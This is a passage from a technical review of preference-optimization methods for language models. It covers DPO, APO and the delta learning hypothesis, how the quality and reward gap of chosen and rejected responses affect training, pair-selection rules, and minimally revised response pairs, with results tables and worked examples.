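Raising the probability of the chosen response is not always desirable, either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs where the chosen response deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. The labels are correct, but the model gets worse if it imitates the chosen responses. For such data they propose a second loss, APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one more.

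They tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported the MixEval-Hard score of the best of 18 checkpoints for each run. When the chosen responses came mostly from weaker models, APO-down gained 2.70 points, DPO 1.10 and APO-zero 0.80. When GPT-4-turbo had written the chosen responses by revising Llama's own answers, APO-zero gained 7.65 points and DPO 0.55, while APO-down lost 1.05. The order of the losses fits the theory, but the gap between them depends on the test questions. On a later version of the benchmark, APO-zero gained 5.95 points from the revised answers and DPO gained 5.05.

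## Does the chosen response matter more than the rejected one?

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately, and found that the quality of the chosen response had a much larger effect on how well the trained model chatted. By contrast, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that chosen responses worse than a model's own can still improve it, provided the rejected ones are even worse. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences.

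### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, and gathered five responses to each. They scored the responses with a reward model and sorted each set of five into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. They then ran DPO at β = 0.1, using responses from one tier as chosen and from another as rejected.

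The table gives the results for UltraFeedback. The gap is the difference between the two tiers' average reward scores, and these averages ranged from −8.54 for the worst tier to −0.93 for the best. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, and the last column averages the scores on MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and GSM8K (mathematics).

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Win rate (%) | Average of four other tests |
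|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

When the chosen responses came from the best tier, taking the rejected ones from the worst tier instead of the high tier widened the gap between them by 5.3 and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. When the rejected responses came from the worst tier, taking the chosen ones from the best tier instead of the low tier widened the gap by only 4.0 but raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Pairs with best responses chosen and high ones rejected also gave a higher win rate than pairs with high responses chosen and worst ones rejected, although their gap was less than half as large.

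The difference is much smaller on the other four tests, where the same two changes gained about 2 and 3 points, and high over worst did better than best over high. Pan and colleagues' claim that the rejected response has limited influence therefore rests largely on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark. AlpacaEval's judge model and the reward model that sorted the responses both rate general chat answers, which is probably why the win rate follows the chosen tier so closely.

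On Open Assistant 2, the win rate rose from 15.2% to 20.9% as the chosen responses improved from low to best. With the best responses as chosen, it stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% regardless of the rejected tier. But all of these runs lowered the model's score on IFEval, which measures how well it follows precise instructions. The score fell from 74.3 to 72.3 when the best responses were chosen over the worst, and to 66.5 when low-tier responses were chosen over the worst.

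Pan and colleagues also built six datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the quality of the chosen responses from the gap.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The first two rows share the same chosen responses, as do the next two, and a wider gap added 1.4 points in one pair of rows and 0.8 in the other. At a gap of about 3.5, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. At a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1 points. Keeping the gap constant meant improving the rejected responses too, so these last two gains reflect changes to both responses, not just the chosen one.

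### When the rejected responses cancel out

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses in one setting. In that setting, the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the policy generates new rejected responses at every training step, independently of the chosen ones.

At a margin of zero, the weight σ(−m) is one half, so the average gradient is

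$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The second average is zero, because probabilities add up to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Suppose a policy has two responses, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and a single adjustable score that favours A. Raising the score changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.8. Averaged over samples from the policy, the rate is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the rejected responses are sampled from the policy, the gradient terms that lower their probability therefore cancel on average. This leaves only the terms that raise the probability of the chosen responses, which equal the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2.

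For margins close to zero, Pan and colleagues replace σ(−m) with the straight line 1/2 − m/4. This adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big).$$

The argument for the linear approximation assumes a small β, but the margin also depends on how far the log-ratios have moved. At a margin of 2, the true weight is 0.12 but the approximation gives 0. At a margin of 5, it gives −0.75, which would reverse the update. The result therefore best describes the start of training, when margins are still small.

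It also depends on sampling the rejected responses from the current policy. If the policy in the example moves to 0.9 for A while the rejected responses still come from the old mixture, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. DPO subtracts this average, so the outdated rejected responses push the policy further towards A. Ordinary DPO datasets stay fixed, so their rejected responses also push the policy.

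To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained one model by DPO on best-tier chosen responses paired with fresh rejected ones, and another by SFT on only the chosen responses. The win rate was 37.6% with DPO and 35.8% with SFT on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% respectively on Open Assistant 2. Scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point, although DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons. SFT alone can therefore account for most of the improvement on these data.

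### A response is only as good as its opponents

Kim and colleagues analyse how often good responses should appear in a dataset. They derive the change in a response's log-ratio after one training step, under the simplification, discussed earlier, that training on one response leaves the others alone. Apart from a factor for how strongly the model's weights affect the response, the change is proportional to

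$$p(y)\,\big[P(y)-P_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here p(y) is how often the response appears in pairs, P(y) is its true average win rate against the responses it is paired with, and P_θ(y) is the win rate implied by the policy's current margins. Before training, every implied win rate is 50%. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons therefore starts with an upward push of 0.4 times its frequency, and this push shrinks as the implied win rate approaches 90%.

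Kim and colleagues conclude that more frequent high-quality responses give a stronger training signal. They also recommend repeated rounds of DPO, in which a better policy helps supply better responses. But their expression depends on quality only through the win rate. An excellent response that always meets equally excellent ones wins half the time and gets no push, while a mediocre response that wins 90% of the time against very poor ones gets the full 0.4.

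### Two weak responses can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues hypothesise that some preference pairs improve a model even though their chosen responses are no better than what the model already produces, which they call the delta learning hypothesis. For such pairs, SFT on the chosen responses would be useless or harmful, and any gain must come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

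A pilot experiment removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two Llama models were then trained on the remaining data, either by DPO on the pairs or by SFT on the chosen responses. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

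An artificial experiment makes the effect easier to see. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Swapping the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings rather than to match the number in the chosen answers, so it went far beyond any example in the data. DPO could also increase a useful quality beyond the level in the chosen responses in this way.

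To test general ability, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then used its answers as the chosen responses and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The DPO gain is small, but it seems to have depended on which answer was preferred, since DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

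The largest experiment used the 271,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3, the final model developed from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rank them. Geng and colleagues replaced those ranked responses with pairs in which one small model wrote the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

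| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Chosen model's own score | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 dataset | – | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs matched the original dataset's performance even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's original preference data.

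The models described as weak have low average scores, but some do well on particular benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may have come partly from learning from a model that was better at mathematics. The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B are stronger evidence, because the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet DPO raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

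### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the effect for logistic regression, a classifier that outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. On average, each training step moves the student's weights along the difference between the teachers' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1.

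Suppose the perfect weights are (1, 0, 0) and the student's are (0.8, 0.6, 0), which makes the student about 80% accurate. The better teacher's weights are (0.3, 0, 0.954) and the worse teacher's are (0.1, 0, 0.995), which make them about 60% and 53% accurate. Adding the better teacher's weights to the student's reduces the student's accuracy to 75%. Adding the difference between the teachers' weights, (0.2, 0, −0.041), instead raises it to 83%. Subtracting the worse teacher's weights removes most of the error the teachers share and keeps the better teacher's advantage in the first weight.

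In general, the student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_\Delta)>0.$$

Each α is the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the perfect ones, with subscript c for the better teacher, r for the worse one and 0 for the student. The vector e₀ is the part of the student's weights that points in a wrong direction, and e_Δ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. If the better teacher had weights (0.3, 0.954, 0), and so made the same mistake as the student, the expression would be negative and the same step would reduce accuracy to 66%.

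Such an overlap is rare when random classifiers have many inputs. For an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 inputs. Language models aren't random in this way, because models from the same family or trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO, without a reference model or the weight σ(−m). It therefore shows how delta learning can work, but can't be used to predict when it will.

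### Delta learning in reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, applies delta learning to long written reasoning. Further SFT on reasoning written by the larger model Qwen3 32B had begun to harm Olmo, but the same texts provided a useful training signal again when they were used as chosen responses and paired with much worse rejected ones.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on these same pairs, in which Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected responses. DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of a model of conventional design. Instella-MoE sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and a balancing mechanism spreads the tokens among them. When the developers switched this mechanism off during DPO, training improved the quality of responses and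 preserved reasoning ability. The training settings had therefore caused the failure, although anyone looking only at the benchmark scores would have seen what looked like a problem with the pairs.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong pairs by training Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems from a set of 16,500. In the weak pairs, the chosen solution came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, with no check on whether either was correct. In the strong pairs, both solutions came from the much more capable DeepSeek-R1, and the chosen one was verified as correct and the rejected one as incorrect. DPO improved the model by similar amounts on both kinds of pair, while SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

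They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and programming rose. Better chosen solutions also widened the gap, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In another of their experiments, part of the gain from training didn't depend on preferring right answers to wrong ones. When both solutions in each pair came from Nemotron-4B, preferring correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best mathematics score, 73.0% compared with 71.1% before training. But all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers improved on the starting score, including incorrect over correct.

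### Do the two results conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from how good the chosen responses were compared with the trained model's own. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best UltraFeedback responses nearly tripled Tülu's win rate. They report no SFT results for the lower tiers, so we can't tell whether any of their chosen responses were too weak for SFT to help. Geng and colleagues deliberately looked for chosen responses this weak.

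The theorem about fresh rejected responses is also compatible with delta learning, because Geng and colleagues' rejected responses came from a weaker model, so their pushes don't cancel. By the same algebra, if the chosen responses are sampled from the policy, their upward pushes cancel at the start of training and the initial signal comes entirely from the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues' experiment with Llama's own answers comes close to this case, but it used the most probable token at each step instead of random samples.

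However, Pan and colleagues go too far when they call it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones. Their argument assumes β = 1 in their optimal-policy formula, but they trained at β = 0.1, where the formula predicts that the model will exaggerate the traits of the chosen responses instead of imitating them. The experiment with bold headings shows this, and the gains from Qwen 2.5 1.5B suggest that useful abilities can be exaggerated too.

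Studies disagree about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Once the chosen responses reached Tülu's level, improving them further brought little gain. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, found that results kept improving up to their best tier of chosen responses.

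Differences in measurement may explain some of this. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the eleven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged. Pan and colleagues also picked the best response to each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues used every response from one model, regardless of quality. For each chosen model, Geng and colleagues plotted only the most successful rejected model, which could hide differences that appear with a less suitable one. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

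DPO can also fail when the chosen responses are excellent. When Geng and colleagues paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, Tülu got worse, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

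### When neither quality nor a gap is enough

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairing a capable model's chosen responses with a weaker model's rejected ones doesn't guarantee a gain. They started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model, such as Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), and repeated this with several pairs of models. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score of 38.75 by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from single-pair data.

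Their explanation is that the policy learns to recognise the two authors instead of learning what makes a response good. If the chosen model uses some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bold text in 70% of its responses and the other in 20%, guessing from bold text which model wrote which response is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. In the data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Policies trained on single-pair data ranked more of their training pairs correctly than policies trained on the original data, but did worse on the benchmarks. These results are consistent with style causing the failure, but Curci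 and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and train again, so they haven't shown that it did.

The original data also had a judge's labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using only two models. To isolate it better, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to decide which response was chosen. The average gain rose from 0.55 points with single-pair data to 1.45 with nine models for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B-IT. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained slightly more than it had with single-pair data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct slightly less.

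These results are hard to reconcile with the 6 points that Tülu gained from a single pair of Qwen models. AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, accounts for about 2 of those points, and Curci and colleagues used no chat benchmark. But Tülu gained just over 4 points on average across the other ten tests, so the choice of benchmarks explains only part of the difference.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a smaller failure, on questions that require a model to search for several facts. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs from the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the search model ZeroSearch lowered its score on the MuSiQue benchmark by 1.3 points. An audit of seven such sources found that the larger models were more accurate overall, but only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one response that exactly matched the reference answer and one that didn't. In most of the other pairs both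 answers were wrong, so the only evidence that the chosen response was better was that it came from the larger model.

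## How far apart should the two responses be, and where should they differ?

When researchers sample several responses to each prompt, they usually score them all with a reward model, then take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Five samples per prompt are common. Sampling more should help, because it raises the quality of the chosen response and widens the gap between it and the rejected one.

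Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses per prompt helps only up to a point. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and used DPO to train Llama to prefer the best response to the worst. Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.8% before training to 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but was only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. In three other models, the win rate also fluctuated or eventually fell as the number of samples grew, though less sharply.

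### Seven positions in the range of scores

To find out which pairs work better, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They picked the lowest- and highest-scoring responses and the five whose scores were closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, so they built one dataset for each pairing and trained four models on every dataset, for 84 runs in all.

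Suppose 20 responses to one prompt have these invented scores: 1.5, 2.6, 4.0, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.3, 5.5, 5.7, 6.0, 7.4 and 8.5. Their mean is 5.0 and their standard deviation is 1.4.

| Position | Target score | Response picked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | – | 1.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| μ − σ | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| μ | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| μ + σ | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| μ + 2σ | 7.8 | 7.4 |
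| Highest | – | 8.5 |

The usual rule would pair the two extremes, 8.5 and 1.5. The pairing that did best in most of the experiments, μ + 2σ over μ − 2σ, would pair 7.4 with 2.6.

The next table gives the win rates (%) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a follow-up with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Highest-scoring chosen | μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
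| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues found that training clearly worked less well when the rejected response was either the worst of all or almost as good as the chosen one. They also conclude that a rejected response near μ − 2σ is crucial, but their results don't support so strong a claim. With the highest-scoring response as chosen, moving the rejected one from μ − 2σ up to the mean lowered the win rate by only 0.9 points, and a win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Even the worst of these pairings beat the untrained model.

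They also tried rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, and got win rates close to those for the lowest-scoring response. These results add little, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average 2.7σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ is usually the lowest-scoring one.

For practical use, they recommend taking the highest-scoring of all n responses as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as rejected. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages 1.16σ below the mean, much nearer to μ − σ. In the invented example, five random scores might be 4.0, 4.6, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.7, which would make 4.0 the rejected response. All four models still improved as n grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. One would expect this if any rejected response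 between μ − 2σ and the mean is good enough.

It is less clear why the worst of many samples makes a bad rejected response. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the reward gap between best and worst grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), so the loss saturates. However, the DPO loss contains the policy's log-ratios, not the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with a margin of zero whatever its reward gap. The loss could still saturate if the worst response in 400 is so odd that the policy quickly learns to recognise it. Such a response might break off halfway or answer a different question, and a model can learn to avoid these failures without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

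### Why earlier studies favoured the widest gap

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and compared several ways of pairing them. Their own method considers all 120 possible pairs and keeps those whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. They express the threshold as a Bradley–Terry probability, so 0.85 means a gap of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The table shows their results on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10, and the win rate is from an earlier version of AlpacaEval.

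| Pairing rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Best over random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| Best over worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| Gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| Gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| Gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

Khaki and colleagues took these results as support for strongly contrasting pairs. The win rates each have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so best-over-worst pairs could have done better than best-over-random pairs by chance. On a second set of prompts, best-over-random pairs had a slightly higher win rate but a lower MT-Bench score. Lowering the threshold from 1.73 to 1.39 raised the win rate to 79.7% on the first set but cut it from 74.9% to 67.6% on the second.

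*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for image generation, using four images per prompt, which can form six pairs. Training on only the pair with the largest reward gap gave the fastest progress and the best final model. Training on only the pair with the smallest gap gave the slowest progress, and using all six pairs gave results in between.

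These findings don't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' once the number of samples is taken into account. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of n samples lie on average this far above and below the mean:

| Samples | 4 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from mean (in σ) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The worst of 4, 5 or 16 samples is therefore still in the range where rejected responses worked well. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, win rates started to fall between 20 and 60 samples, which is also where the worst response drops below μ − 2σ. At the sample sizes most builders use, pairing the best response with the worst thus produces much the same pairs as avoiding the extreme worst.

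A wide gap can also appear to help when the improvement comes from a better chosen response. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of more candidates mainly to better chosen responses. Xiao and colleagues' recipe is consistent with this, since it improves only the chosen response as the number of candidates grows.

Prompts also differ in how much their responses vary. If every response to an easy question scores between 7.0 and 7.4, with σ = 0.1, a rule based on μ ± 2σ still produces a pair about 0.4 apart, and much of that difference may be scoring noise. A fixed threshold of 1.73 would drop this prompt but could yield dozens of pairs from a prompt whose scores vary widely. Khaki and colleagues found that their threshold still beat best-over-worst pairs on MT-Bench after they cut the number of pairs to match.

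### Errors in the scores and pairs that are too hard

Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest scores also selects for large errors by the reward model. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a score's distance from the mean is then error. The highest-scoring of five responses would score 1.6 above the mean but be only 0.8 above it in quality. For the highest-scoring of 400, the figures would be 4.2 and 2.1. The quality gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses still grows with n, so such errors could explain diminishing returns but not a fall in performance. Rare, very large errors could do more damage. Errors in the highest scores are unlikely to explain Xiao and colleagues' results, because with a suitable rejected response, the highest-scoring chosen response did about as well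 as the one at μ + 2σ.

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a pair in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one. The language model's implicit reward, which in DPO is β times the log-ratio, was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. Someone building a dataset might look for pairs with a large reward gap that the language model hasn't learned yet by subtracting the implicit reward gap from the reward model's gap. For this pair, the result is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected.

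Huang and colleagues' measure, which they call alignment potential, ignores the direction of both gaps:

$$M_{\mathrm{AP}}=|\Delta r|-|\Delta\hat r|.$$

Here Δ is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward. The mislabelled pair now gets 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The measure is highest for pairs that combine a large reward gap with a small implicit reward gap, which reconciles earlier advice to look for one or the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it both did better when trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential than on the same share picked by either gap alone or at random.

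If the reward model is right about a pair and the language model is confidently wrong, alignment potential gives the pair the same low score, although training on it may help the most. At the start of DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so alignment potential equals the plain reward gap. The two differ only once training has changed the policy, or when the implicit reward is defined differently. SimPO, a variant of DPO, defines it using the average log-probability per token, without a reference model.

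Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each pair is to learn. They split a dataset in half, ran DPO on one half and computed the DPO loss on every pair in the other. Pairs with a higher loss count as harder. For example, a held-out margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a margin of −1 gives a loss of 1.31. They used three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the same pairs early and the same pairs late.

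Four models did better when trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback than when trained on all of it. With a smaller dataset and Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity.

They also argue that wrong labels are not the main reason, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the damage. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, so the experiment only shows that most of the original labels were probably right. A high held-out loss can come from a wrong label, a tiny quality gap or a real but unusual preference. Removing hard pairs may therefore have some of the same effect as requiring a minimum gap.

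The theory in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) favours pairs with a large reward gap where the policy already gives the better response a much higher probability than the worse one. DPO converges faster on these easy pairs, but faster convergence doesn't guarantee a better model. Training on pairs made from the best and worst of 400 samples led to a low training loss but a poor win rate.

### Editing a response instead of writing another

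Two pairs with the same quality gap can teach very different things, depending on what else separates the responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified policy whose log-ratio is a weighted sum of a response's features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Write φ for the features, v for the weights and δ = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) for the difference between the two responses. A training step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

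$$\Delta v=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta.$$

A feature that is equal in both responses has no effect on the weights, while a difference in a feature changes its weight in proportion to the size of the difference. Suppose the three features are correct facts, hundreds of words and number of headings. If two models wrote the responses independently, the difference δ might be (1, 3, 4). The step would then increase the weight on length three times as much as the weight on correctness, and the weight on headings four times as much. If the chosen response were a careful edit of the rejected one, δ might be (1, 0.5, 0), and the step would mostly increase the weight on correctness.

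D'Oosterlinck and colleagues build pairs of the second kind with a method they call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). The model under training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes the rejected response. GPT-4-turbo then revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, Llama judged the relevance of "a restaurant in Paris" to a table of restaurants and counted two in Paris instead of three. The revision corrected the count and kept Llama's outline.

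This removes many differences that come from pairing two independent answers, such as differences in structure or choice of examples. But the chosen responses also come from a stronger model, which alone could explain any improvement. To separate the two effects, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a control dataset in which GPT-4-turbo answered the same 32,000 prompts from scratch. In a third dataset, GPT-4-turbo only judged which of two Llama answers was better.

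The table gives the change in MixEval-Hard score, again at each run's best checkpoint. Overlap is the percentage of distinct tokens across the two responses that appear in both.

| Chosen response | Overlap (%) | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | 43 | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24 | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| The better of two Llama answers | 39 | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |

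The first two rows are the best evidence that irrelevant differences matter. GPT-4-turbo's own answers were the better examples to imitate, since SFT gained more from them. But the score fell by 5 points when DPO contrasted them with Llama's answers, and using the revisions instead avoided that loss. This result would also fit Curci and colleagues' explanation for their failures, which is that the policy learns to recognise the two authors.

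However, the revisions beat the dataset of two judged Llama answers only with APO-zero, the loss that keeps pushing up the chosen response's likelihood. With DPO, training on the judged answers raised the score by 4.00 points, far more than training on the revisions did. On the later version of the benchmark, DPO did about equally well with both datasets. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that under DPO the chosen responses' implicit reward rose at first but then dropped towards the low values produced by APO-down. Likelihood displacement may therefore have cancelled some of the benefit of the cleaner revised pairs.

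The revised answers were an average of 1,108 characters apart from the originals, nearly as far as two Llama answers were from each other (1,258). They also differed from the originals in length, and DPO on the revisions made the model's answers 966 characters longer, compared with 341 for DPO on the judged Llama answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a dataset builder could instruct the reviser not to add length.

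### Marking the faulty part of an utterance

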